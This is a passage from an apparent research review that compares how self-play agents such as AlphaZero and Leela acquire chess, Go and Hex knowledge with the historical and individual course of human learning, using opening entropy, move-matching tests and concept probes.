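For people, pᵢ is the share of games that begin with move i. For AlphaZero, it is the probability the policy gives that move. The result, in bits, is 0 if every game begins the same way, 1 if players divide evenly between two moves, and 4.32 if they choose all 20 equally often.

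Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of moves, the number of equally popular moves that would produce the same entropy. If 94% of games began with one move and 6% with another, the entropy would be about 0.33 bits and the effective number about 1.3.

| | Entropy at the start | Entropy at the end | Effective number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1400–1800 to the late twentieth century | 0.33 bits | 1.87 bits | 1.3 to 3.7 |
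| AlphaZero, first run | 4.32 bits | 2.76 bits | 20 to 6.8 |
| AlphaZero, second run | 4.32 bits | 2.81 bits | 20 to 7.0 |
| AlphaZero, third run | 4.32 bits | 3.02 bits | 20 to 8.1 |

Most of the earliest recorded games begin with 1.e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares. The same move by the queen's pawn, 1.d4, became slightly more popular centuries later, in the early twentieth century, and players later turned more to the flexible 1.c4 and 1.Nf3. AlphaZero instead took up 1.e4 and 1.d4 at about the same time, starting at around 25,000 training steps.

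The human and AlphaZero entropy figures were much closer at the end than at the start, although AlphaZero's choices were still about twice as widely spread. But entropy measures only the spread of choices, so a community that always opened with a poor move would have the same entropy as one that always opened with 1.e4.

### The Berlin defence

McGrath and colleagues also examined one opening, the Ruy Lopez, in more detail. It begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, when White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's central pawn. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn. In the Berlin defence, Black plays 3...Nf6 and attacks White's central pawn instead.

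The Berlin Defence comes early in the human order if dated by its first appearance, but late if dated by its acceptance at the top level. According to Chess.com's *Ruy López Opening*, it appears in databases about 40 years before 3...a6. It then went out of fashion for much of the twentieth century, until Kramnik used it against Garry Kasparov in their world championship match in 2000. Schulz (2025), in *25 Years Ago*, calls the defence "rediscovered" and describes how Kramnik neutralised Kasparov's attacking power with it.

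In one AlphaZero run, the policy quickly adopted the Berlin after about 100,000 of its million training steps. Although this was early in the run, the agent could already have been very strong by human standards. When Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess, it overtook Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person, after about 300,000 steps. Kramnik was also a very strong player when he revived the Berlin, so the two adoptions might look closer together if compared by playing strength.

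Other runs settled on a different reply. The table gives the policy's probabilities at the end of training for four runs that differed only in their random starting parameters.

| Run | Berlin (3...Nf6) | Traditional reply (3...a6) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Someone who trained only one of these networks could mistake its preference for a fact about chess. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), an earlier study of rule changes, reports that AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin in ordinary chess and compares this to the human consensus that the defence is solid. The four runs show that a network can become very strong with either reply.

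Many experts today consider the two replies equally good, so a learner has little reason to find one before the other. Even if all learners had to acquire the main ideas of chess in the same order, they could still learn the Berlin at different points. The Berlin therefore shows that part of the order can vary, but it is weak evidence against a natural order elsewhere.

A single network is also a poor stand-in for a community of players. Across the four runs, the Berlin averages about 49% and 3...a6 about 45%. Those averages resemble a community split between two defences, but each network plays one of them almost exclusively.

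### Corner sequences in Go

The nearest thing to a history of AlphaGo Zero's openings is Silver and colleagues' timeline of its corner sequences. After 10 hours of training, the agent favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours, the professional sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point on the third line from each edge. It later preferred a variation that people had not known.

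In the timeline, human knowledge appears partway through training and is later replaced. Silver and colleagues did not date the same sequences in human play, so their results don't show whether the agent found them in the historical order. Some of the dates also mean little. For example, one of the five human sequences in the timeline never reached a frequency of 0.003%, so its first appearance could easily have been an accident of random play.

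### Why AlphaZero's choices narrowed

The direction of AlphaZero's change follows almost entirely from how it starts. A network with random parameters gives all 20 first moves roughly the same probability, so its entropy starts near 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 moves. Any agent that starts this way and learns to prefer some moves to others will narrow its options, whether or not its later discoveries follow human history.

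The human record has no such starting point. The first game in the database that McGrath and colleagues used dates from 1475, and its players had presumably learned chess from others. McGrath and colleagues note that their human data reflect the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's data include its games as a beginner. They do not settle why the two trends are opposite.

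Individual people may also narrow their options as they improve. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) uses a different kind of entropy, the uncertainty players face over possible continuations during a game. At every stage of the game, it was highest for beginners and lowest for experts. This doesn't measure first moves, but it suggests that AlphaZero's narrowing could resemble a single player's progress, even though it is the opposite of what happened in the community over time.

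The final figures also depend on the training method, including the noise that self-play adds to the policy's probabilities. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues give the formula

P = 0.75p + 0.25η

where p is the policy's probability for a move and η is the noise. Suppose an agent considered two first moves equally good and the other 18 worthless. Without noise, the effective number of moves would be 2. If the noise fell evenly on all 20 moves and the search did nothing to correct it, the effective number would be 5.6, most of the way to AlphaZero's final figures.

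The search corrects much of the effect of noise, as the Ruy Lopez results show. AlphaZero used the same kind of noise there, yet in the second run the policy gave the Berlin 92.8% and all other replies only 7.2%. If noise also diverted 7.2% of the probability at the first move, it would raise the effective number of first moves from 2 to only about 3. Noise therefore probably explains only some of the final spread. AlphaZero may also have valued several first moves so similarly that training did little to narrow the choice.

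Other training methods would give different figures. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system that starts about half of its training games with random legal openings of up to eight plies and the rest from saved positions, so the agent often does not choose the first move. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's late shift towards 1.d4, because its training games were played quickly and with deliberate randomness.

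### Which human games survive

One problem with the human figures is that only 135 games represent the four centuries from 1400 to 1800. Still, a few extra games would not remove the trend. In a set of 135 games with only two first moves, five games with the rarer move would give 0.23 bits and twelve would give 0.43, both far below the modern 1.87.

The larger worry is that the surviving games may not be typical. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) observes that before the 1950s only interesting games were recorded. If a player in 1650 tried an odd first move and lost a dull game, probably nobody wrote it down. Early chess could therefore have been more varied than the figure of 0.33 bits suggests, though no one can say by how much.

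McGrath and colleagues also had to change how they sampled games. They used 1,175 games from 1800 to 1850, 9,615 from the next fifty years, and roughly 10,000 per decade after that. They chose twentieth-century games at random until 1970, excluding any shorter than 20 moves, and then used games by the highest-rated players. Part of any change around 1970 may therefore reflect the switch to those players. The 2016 analysis, which used a different collection, found that first moves fluctuated most between 1900 and 1960 and then became more stable, so the widening was probably not steady.

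Players also copy each other, so a move can become popular without being newly understood. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) treats 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 as a record of social learning. It distinguishes players who choose successful moves from those who choose the moves of successful people. The Berlin's revival fits both descriptions, because the defence worked and the man who played it became world champion. The study also describes earlier research by Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath on the first moves in about 31,000 Go games, where a move's popularity may also reflect copying.

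Teaching adds to the effect. If teachers recommend 1.e4 to every pupil, it will dominate the recorded games even when players know that other moves are good. Entropy would then rise when teachers relax their advice, perhaps long after players discovered that the other moves were good. A self-play agent has something like fashions, since it trains on its own recent games, but it doesn't learn from champions or textbooks.

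### Human games after strong engines

Recent human games are the least suitable for this comparison, even though they are more numerous and better recorded, because people have learned from chess engines for decades. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* notes that players ask engines to evaluate particular positions and have also drawn lessons from AlphaZero's games. If grandmasters now play an opening that AlphaZero often plays, they may have found it independently, or they may have copied it from AlphaZero or another engine. The agreement is evidence of a natural order of learning only if they found it independently.

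The cut-off date for chess is hard to choose. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World* dates Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to 1997 and AlphaZero's over Stockfish to 2017. Ending the record in 2017 would exclude direct imitation of AlphaZero but include twenty years of advice from other strong engines. Ending it before 1997 is safer, and would exclude Kramnik's revival of the Berlin. The late-twentieth-century figure of 1.87 bits is much less likely to reflect engine advice than the grandmaster games McGrath and colleagues used for the Ruy Lopez, which run to 2018.

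Go has a longer usable record, because professional games from before October 2015 should be almost free of machine influence. Until AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui that month, Go programs had reached only strong amateur level.

### A better comparison

A fairer test would start the agent's history at the checkpoint that plays about as well as the players in the earliest usable games. Each checkpoint would also need to play without added noise, because the noise would make its openings more random than those of human tournament players.

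A comparison with human players needs separate entropy figures for individuals and for the community. If half of all players always open with 1.e4 and the other half always open with 1.d4, the community has an entropy of 1 bit, but each player has an entropy of 0. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) shows that measuring individuals is practical. It calculates the entropy of each player's openings on Lichess, from a collection of 123 million games by nearly a million players, though the analysis covers only fast games. A single AlphaZero run should be compared with an individual player, and a large set of runs with the community.

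First moves are also too small a part of chess to represent its history. McGrath and colleagues chose them because human frequencies are easy to estimate there, and they acknowledge that this leaves out middlegame themes and the growing understanding of endgames. The 2020 study of rule changes measured AlphaZero's entropy over the first 20 plies, which covers much more of the opening. Human games are difficult to measure this way because there are too many possible sequences of moves. With 25 moves available at each ply, six plies can be played in about 244 million ways, far more than the number of games in any historical sample.

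Researchers could avoid that problem by dating particular ideas, such as a type of sacrifice or a plan in a common endgame. For each idea, they could collect positions where it is the best choice and find when human players and the agent's checkpoints first chose it in, say, half of them. They could then compare the two orders using Kendall's τ. Training the agent several times would show which pairs of ideas it learns in the same order in every run. Only those pairs would properly test whether self-play repeats human history, because the order of the others can change with the random starting parameters, as can the choice between the Berlin and 3...a6.

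## Do weak self-play checkpoints play like weak human players?

If an agent learns in roughly the human order, a checkpoint that plays about as well as a weak club player should know roughly what that player knows and make similar mistakes. Researchers can test this without identifying specific skills. They take positions from games between people, let the program choose a move in each, and check whether the human player chose the same one. The share of positions in which the moves match is the program's move-matching accuracy.

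McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used this measure to study whether weakening a strong program makes its play more human or less, a question they call the attenuation problem. Developers can weaken a program by limiting its search or, if it learned by self-play, by using a version from early in its training. Chess websites offer weakened programs as opponents. Many players felt that these programs were easier to beat but no more human, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg knew of no measurements that established whether the players were right.

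### The test

The researchers used games from Lichess, where the average rating was 1525, and sorted them into nine bins of 100 rating points, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. They drew 10,000 games from each bin, with both players rated in that bin's range, and left out the very fastest kinds of game. They also removed the first ten plies of each game, which players often know by heart, and all moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, who may be moving almost at random. About 500,000 positions remained in each bin.

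A program that plays like people of a particular level should have its highest accuracy in that level's bin and do worse in the bins on either side. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested three families of programs:

- Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source version of AlphaZero. They chose eight versions that differed greatly in strength.
- Stockfish searches in a more traditional way. They limited it to depths from 1 to 15.
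- Maia is a set of nine networks that they built on AlphaZero's design and trained on human games, with 12 million games from a single bin for each network. Maia plays the move that its network considers most likely for a person, without tree search.

The table shows the highest accuracy of five versions from each family, and the bin in which each version reached it.

| Program | Highest accuracy | Bin |
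|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1300 | 51.8% | 1400 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1700 | 52.7% | 1800 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
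| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

The results by rating bin suggest that weak checkpoints play somewhat like weak players. The three weakest Leela versions matched the weakest players' moves more often than those of other players, and the strongest version matched the strongest players' moves most often. But the differences between bins were small. Leela 2700, for example, matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

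The accuracies are evidence against the idea that weak self-play checkpoints play like weak human players. A player choosing at random among 25 legal moves would match a person's move 4% of the time, so even Leela 1000 had clearly learned something that people also know. But its best accuracy was only about half of Maia 1100's. The lowest accuracy for any Maia model in these bins was 46%, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Leela's best accuracy with players of any level was also 46%.

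Stockfish predicted the strongest players' moves best at every search depth, so searching less deeply did not appear to make it match weaker players. It was less accurate at depth 5 than at depth 1, and almost equally accurate at depths 11 and 15, although those two differ considerably in strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg concluded that the way Stockfish gets stronger or weaker has little to do with the way people do.

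### Which players the weak versions resemble

The bins contain different positions, so a small difference between bins may come from the positions. Weak players' games might, for instance, contain more obvious captures. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg avoided this problem by also measuring how often each pair of programs chose the same move across all the test positions.

| Program | Agreement with Maia 1100 | Agreement with Maia 1900 |
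|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 32% | 28% |
| Leela 1600 | 39% | 36% |
| Leela 2200 | 48% | 45% |
| Leela 3200 | 57% | 63% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 43% | 46% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 42% | 46% |

The two Maia models chose the same move in 65% of positions. In those positions, any other program must match both or neither, so the gap between the two columns comes entirely from the remaining 35%. For Leela 1000 the gap is 4 points, so where the Maia models disagreed, it chose the weaker model's move more often than the stronger model's, by about 11 percentage points (4 divided by 35). Leela 3200 chose the stronger model's move more often, by about 17 points. These figures are approximate because the published agreement rates are rounded to whole percentages.

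As Leela trained, its preferences shifted from the moves of weaker players towards those of stronger ones. Random play can't explain the early preference, since a program that moved at random would choose each Maia model's move equally often. Stockfish, by contrast, preferred the stronger model's moves even at depth 1. This is modest evidence that self-play agents and people improve in partly the same direction.

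The resemblance is weak, though. Leela 1000 agreed with Leela 1600 in 44% of positions, more often than with any Maia model. Leela 3200, the strongest of the five versions, agreed with Maia 1100 more often than the other four did. A superhuman version of Leela would therefore predict a weak player's moves better than a weak version would.

### Giving the checkpoints a human rating

Leela's labels come from an internal rating system. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn that these ratings are not comparable with Lichess ratings and show only which version is stronger. They also note that the early versions are close to random play. Leela 1000 may therefore be much weaker than anyone in the test. If so, its low accuracy with 1100-rated players doesn't show that it plays differently from people of its own strength. The versions as strong as an average amateur could also fall between two of the versions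 tested.

Maia's labels give the ratings of the people whose games each model learned from, not the model's own playing strength. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest Maia models seem to play better than the people they imitate when they stick to their most probable moves. Averaging over thousands of players removes any one player's odd mistakes. Maia 1900, however, is weaker than players rated 1900 in all but the fastest games.

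A fair test would first measure each checkpoint's strength on the scale used for human players, most directly by having it play people. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes doing this with two programs that imitate people, Allie and Maia. Several versions of them played 7,483 fast games on Lichess against 2,412 people.

An easier method is to play the checkpoints against an engine of known strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* rates checkpoints through matches against Stockfish, limited to a fixed number of positions per move. One checkpoint was rated about 2,331 with 64 searches per move and 2,710 with 400. Because a checkpoint's strength depends on how much it searches, researchers would have to use the same amount of search for the rating and the move-matching test. They would also have to convert the rating to the Lichess scale, since it comes from games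 against engines.

With these ratings, researchers could pick checkpoints that actually play at 1100, 1500 and 1900 and test them in all nine bins. They would also need to know how often two people of the same rating choose the same move, which they could estimate from positions that come up repeatedly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found over a million positions that had each occurred more than ten times, though almost all were from early or late in the game. If a checkpoint matched the moves of people of its own strength about as often as those people matched each other, it would play like a human of that level. If it matched them far less often, it would have reached the same strength with a different mixture of skills.

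Only Tang and colleagues seem to have since compared several Leela versions with human moves, and their results don't settle the question.

| Players | Leela 1500 | Leela 2200 | Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 40.5% | 39.8% | 40.0% |
| 1600–1999 | 44.5% | 44.0% | 44.3% |
| 2000 and above | 48.7% | 47.1% | 47.8% |

All three versions were most accurate for the strongest players, and their accuracies were almost the same. In the 2020 test, Leela 2200 was most accurate for the weakest players, and its accuracy never exceeded 37.1%. Tang and colleagues used Leela only as a baseline for Maia-2, and they don't say which networks they ran or how much search they allowed. Versions of very different strength would be unlikely to have such similar accuracies, so these results probably provide little evidence about weak checkpoints.

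### Adding search to a human model

Leela normally uses tree search, and Maia doesn't. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia a search of ten simulations per move, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Further simulations made no difference. Maia's network estimates what a person is likely to play, mistakes included, while a search favours moves with good consequences. If most players at some level overlook a fork, a search that finds the fork makes the prediction worse.

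Jacob and colleagues later showed that the loss depends on how much weight the search gives to the human policy. As in AlphaGo Zero, the search follows the move with the highest sum of its average value, Q, and a bonus based on the policy:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here P is Maia's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to that move, and N is the number of visits to all moves from the position. The constant c sets the weight of the human policy.

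Suppose Maia gives a natural move a probability of 60% and a better but less obvious one 10%. After 25 visits, the natural move has a Q of 0.4 and 20 visits, and the better move has a Q of 0.6 and 4 visits. With c = 0.5, their totals are 0.47 and 0.65, respectively, so the search picks the better move. With c = 5, the totals are 1.11 and 1.10, so it narrowly picks the natural one.

Jacob and colleagues ran 50 simulations per move and tested each Maia model on players from its own rating band.

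| Model | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Search therefore improves the predictions a little if it stays close to the human policy, but makes them worse if it follows its own values. The 2020 search probably gave the human policy too little weight. The best setting added 0.2 points for players rated 1100 and 1.1 points for those rated 1900, and the best c was also lower for the stronger players. Jacob and colleagues think this is because stronger players plan more deeply, which fits van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that planning depth grows with practice.

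*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) extended the comparison to elite players. The system takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3, a newer model of human play, gives the highest probabilities, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and learns how far to adjust the probabilities. The error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the move the person played. The system reduced this error by 0.5% for players rated 2500–2600, 4.3% for 2800–2900 and 21.9% above 3000.

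We can't conclude from the data that calculation starts to matter at about 2800, because Carlson had Stockfish evaluations for all the games of players above that level but only for the slower games, about 6% of the total, below it. The increase from 2800 upwards is better evidence that stronger players' moves depend more on calculation, though some of it may be because Maia-3 models such highly rated players less well, which leaves more room for improvement.

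### Different mistakes

Weak checkpoints and weak people both play many bad moves, but seldom the same ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted the human moves by how much they reduced the player's chance of winning. All the programs were worse at predicting bad moves than good ones, but almost every Maia model predicted moves of every quality, including blunders, better than every Leela version did.

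Human blunders are partly predictable from the position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a person was about to blunder. Its accuracy was 67.7% from the board alone (guessing would give 50%) and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. For positions that many people had faced, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of them had blundered. Some positions therefore mislead many people in the same way, and there is no particular reason to expect a checkpoint that learned only from its own games to blunder there too.

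People also overlook moves that a search finds easily. In one puzzle from Tang and colleagues, a single move delivers checkmate, but Maia-2 gives that move a probability of only 22% when set to a rating of 1100, and 45% at 1900. A self-play checkpoint that could try every legal move would find the checkmate even with an almost untrained network, because the search scores checkmate as a win using the rules of the game.

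A weak checkpoint's mistakes have to come from positions that its search can't resolve. Kramnik found that AlphaZero's 16,000-step version lost pieces in bad exchanges and that later versions misjudged attacks. Many human amateurs have the same faults. But two players can both misjudge exchanges and still choose different moves, so Kramnik's comparison doesn't contradict Leela's low accuracy at predicting human moves. Nobody seems to have sorted checkpoints' and people's blunders by type, which would show whether the proportions match.

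Stockfish's mistakes probably also differ from people's because reducing its search depth makes it weaker without giving it lapses of attention or familiar patterns. A program limited to depth 5 rarely misses a short tactic but can miss any trap that lies deeper. A person may overlook a threat on the next move, then correctly play a long sequence they know from an endgame book.

### Newer models of human play

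Since 2020, researchers have mostly worked on better models of human players rather than on self-play checkpoints. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games played in 2022.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
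| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

These accuracies aren't directly comparable with Leela's 46%, which was measured on different positions. But they show that human play is more predictable than the first Maia models suggested, so the Leela checkpoints probably fall even further short of the accuracy a program could achieve.

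Some of the improvement comes from information that a self-play agent hardly needs. Maia-3 receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, and Monroe and colleagues found that this raised its accuracy substantially. The best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position, but people form plans and stick to them, so their earlier moves help predict the next one.

Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of the same general design on Leela's self-play games, which made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. The same design can therefore produce either a good imitator of people or a very strong player, depending mainly on the games it learns from. So the kind of network alone probably doesn't explain why Leela's checkpoints play unlike people. The experiment has no weak stage to compare with human beginners, because it used only self-play games from after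 Leela's strength had levelled off.

### A similar test for Go

Researchers could now compare Go checkpoints with both human learners and the history of human play, using a network that KataGo's developers released in July 2024. It was trained on human games instead of self-play. According to *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025), its inputs are the position, both players' ranks and the date of the game. Amateur ranks in Go run from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. The network can also imitate the professional play of a given year, as far back as 1800, according to the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*.

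KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* shows how the network's predicted moves change with player rank in a single position. At 20 kyu, the network predicts that Black will play right next to White's last move. At 1 dan, it predicts moves that make good local shapes, and at 9 dan, it identifies a precise weak point in White's position. According to the release notes, these predictions are like a player's "first instinct with no reading" and are less accurate for strong players, who read ahead.

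Researchers could use this network to find the human rank that a self-play checkpoint most resembles. For each rank r, they would calculate

L(r) = (1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, r)

where aᵢ is the checkpoint's move in position sᵢ, p is the probability that a player of rank r would choose it, and N is the number of positions. The rank with the highest L is the closest match. But some rank will always be the closest, however unlike a human the checkpoint is, so researchers would need to calculate L for real players of that rank too. If the real players scored −2 and the checkpoint −4, people of that rank would typically give their own moves a probability of about 14% and the checkpoint's moves about 2%.

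The same calculation with years in place of ranks would show whether later checkpoints play like professionals from later years. It could also be done separately for each skill. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, so at some point in its training, its moves in ladder positions should match a much lower human rank than its opening moves. A human player of any rank would be unlikely to show so large a gap.

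## Does tree search take the place of tactics that people must learn?

A beginner who misses a checkmate in one usually knows the rules needed to find it but has not yet learned to look for it. An AlphaZero-type agent looks ahead from its first game because tree search is part of the program, so it can play some tactics that its network has not learned. The network learns them later by copying the search. A tactic can therefore appear earlier in training when the agent plays with search than when the network plays alone.

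### How search finds what the network doesn't know

If an untrained chess network faces a position with 30 legal moves, one of which gives checkmate, its policy gives each move a probability of about 3%, and its value output is close to 0 for every position. The search tries every move once before repeating any, so it reaches the checkmate within 30 simulations and scores it as a win, worth +1, under the rules of chess. If the search uses the same bonus as in the Maia experiments, with c = 1, no other move's bonus reaches 1 within 800 simulations. The checkmate then receives all the remaining visits, at least 770 of the 800 that AlphaZero used in its chess training. The agent plays the move, and training pushes the policy's probability for it from 3% towards 96%.

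A capture is different, because winning a queen doesn't end the game and the rules give no points for it. An untrained value output rates the position after the capture at about 0, so the search doesn't favor the capture. The search becomes useful for winning pieces only when the value output begins to reflect material, at about 16,000 steps in AlphaZero's case. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that, in general, search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. They don't have to be accurate everywhere, because the search averages the evaluations of many positions and individual errors tend to cancel out, as Silver and colleagues point out in their chess paper.

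Search also runs out of simulations quickly when the policy doesn't help it choose which moves to examine. A fork takes at least three plies (the fork, the opponent's reply and the capture), and with 30 legal moves per ply, there are 27,000 sequences of that length. This may be why AlphaZero still lost pieces in exchanges after 16,000 training steps, although it searched before every move.

Search helps much more with some skills than with others, so the delay between a skill appearing in the agent and in its raw network should vary by skill. This can change the order in which skills appear. Search can find a short forced win by trying moves, but it depends on the network's value output to identify which of two quiet positions is slightly better. Short tactics should therefore come earlier, relative to positional judgement, in the agent with search than in the raw network.

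### How much finished agents depend on search

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 using the raw network alone. By the usual Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The raw network was also slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015, which Silver and colleagues rated at 3,144 with its own search.

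The difference in training time is just as large. In the shorter training run, AlphaGo Zero with search took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739. The raw network from the longer run was larger, but it was still far below that rating after 40 days. However, the rating tournament allowed five seconds per move, more than ten times as long as the agent had in training, and a shorter search would have produced a smaller gap.

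Overall ratings don't separate tactics from other skills. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) also tested AlphaZero and Leela on 10,000 chess puzzles from Lichess. To solve a puzzle, a program had to play the whole winning sequence. The "value only" versions have no policy, so they choose a move by comparing the positions after each legal move, which amounts to looking one ply ahead.

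| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |

AlphaZero's policy alone failed on 43.9% of the puzzles, while the full agent, which adds search, failed on 4.4%, so search removed 90% of the failures. Even after a full training run, much of AlphaZero's tactical skill came from search. Leela's policy failed on only 11.4%, which shows that a network can learn most of these tactics.

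*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that search prevents the policy from learning a general rule for choosing moves. It tested AlphaZero on a game small enough to calculate the true value of every position. The agent played optimally with search and much worse without it. A modified training method produced a significantly stronger policy, and the agent still played optimally with search. "Prevents" seems too strong, since the loss penalises the policy whenever it differs from the search, whether or not the agent wins. But when search repairs the policy's mistakes, the agent loses few games because of them, so strong play can hide a weak policy. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) also found that AlphaZero's two outputs, its policy and its value, contradicted each other in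 many positions.

### Nine concepts in Hex

To find out whether search comes first, researchers have to run the same tests with and without it throughout training. Lovering and colleagues did this in Hex, studying nine patterns that experienced players recognise.

| Group | Concepts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Guarantee a connection between a player's pieces |
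| Edge | Edge template | Guarantees a connection from a piece to the edge |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | Decide whether an attacker running alongside an edge gets through |
| Negative | Dead cell, captured cell | Mark cells that are not worth filling |

The bridge is the simplest tactic. Two of a player's pieces are separated by two empty cells, each of which touches both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and connects the pieces.

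For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept. Some contained the pattern, and others had the same number of pieces but with the pattern's pieces moved elsewhere. They then trained a second set of probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged in a fixed way. A rearranged board contains the same information, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. Each concept's score, called selectivity, is the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on rearranged ones. It measures how much the network represents Hex patterns beyond what a probe could learn from any arrangement of pieces.

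The playing tests used forced positions because the agent does not favor a quick win over a slow one. In an easier position, it might ignore a bridge and win later by another route. In the bridge test, the opponent has just played into the bridge, and the agent must take the other cell or lose.

The agent played on a 9-by-9 board with 64 simulations per move. Its test results began to improve about halfway through training, and it learned to use the bridge about 60% of the way through. By the end, it could use all seven patterns that help a player connect. The agent with search improved before the policy alone or the probes did, so Lovering and colleagues think the network learns these concepts from the search.

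The comparison with the policy is better evidence for this than the comparison with the probes, because it uses the same positions and the same standard of success and changes only whether the agent searches. The comparison with the probes mixes two kinds of measurement, and a 5% improvement in a probe's accuracy may be harder or easier to reach than a 5% improvement in play. On the ladder concepts, for example, the probes did well so easily that their selectivity was low.

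Search can't have made these discoveries alone, or the agent would have passed the tests from the beginning. A 9-by-9 board has 81 cells, and 64 simulations are barely enough to try every empty one, so the search needs some guidance from the network. Lovering and colleagues found signs of this guidance. The correct move's score began to stand out from the other moves' scores well before the agent reliably chose that move. They call this "pre-conceptual" information. They suspected that it was knowledge of which cells are neighbours, but the network learned that only after the agent's play had begun to improve, so they don't know what the information was. The network may have supplied a vague preference that the search turned into a correct move, which the network then copied.

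All the tests also require the agent to stop a chain that is about to win, and such immediate threats are the kind of problem that a short search solves best. Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether search also comes first when a pattern helps only many moves later.

Lovering and colleagues did probe for such patterns. They called a concept short-term if its pattern was already connected to the player's edges, so that using it would win the game at once, and long-term otherwise. Throughout training, probes detected short-term concepts most accurately in the network's final layers. Long-term concepts were easiest to detect in the middle layers by the end of training. Smaller networks with two and four layers showed the same difference. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need more layers because the network has to check connections across the whole board, or that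 they may be represented near the output because they directly determine the next move.

They see a similar division in McGrath and colleagues' chess results, where probes detect whether a king is in check best in later layers and material imbalance best in earlier ones. However, the difference in chess may arise because material is easier to compute than a line of attack. In either game, a concept's position in the finished network doesn't show when the network learned it.

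### Tactics before positional play

Kramnik remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactical skills before positional ones, and McGrath and colleagues proposed an explanation based on search. They argue that tactics need only short sequences, while positional play requires the agent to foresee how the game will develop many plies later. As with ladders, a search can look further ahead when the policy concentrates its probability on fewer moves. With 800 simulations, it covers about two plies if the policy spreads its probability evenly over 30 moves, and almost five if the policy narrows the choice to four. Positional skill can therefore develop as training reduces the policy's entropy.

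The argument explains why short tactics come early, but it doesn't show that positional skill requires deep search. The value output learns from the results of complete games, so a network could learn that a certain pawn structure tends to lose without searching as far as the loss. TD-Gammon learned sophisticated positional concepts in backgammon without any tree search. Positional skill might instead come late because small positional advantages rarely decide games between players who keep losing pieces.

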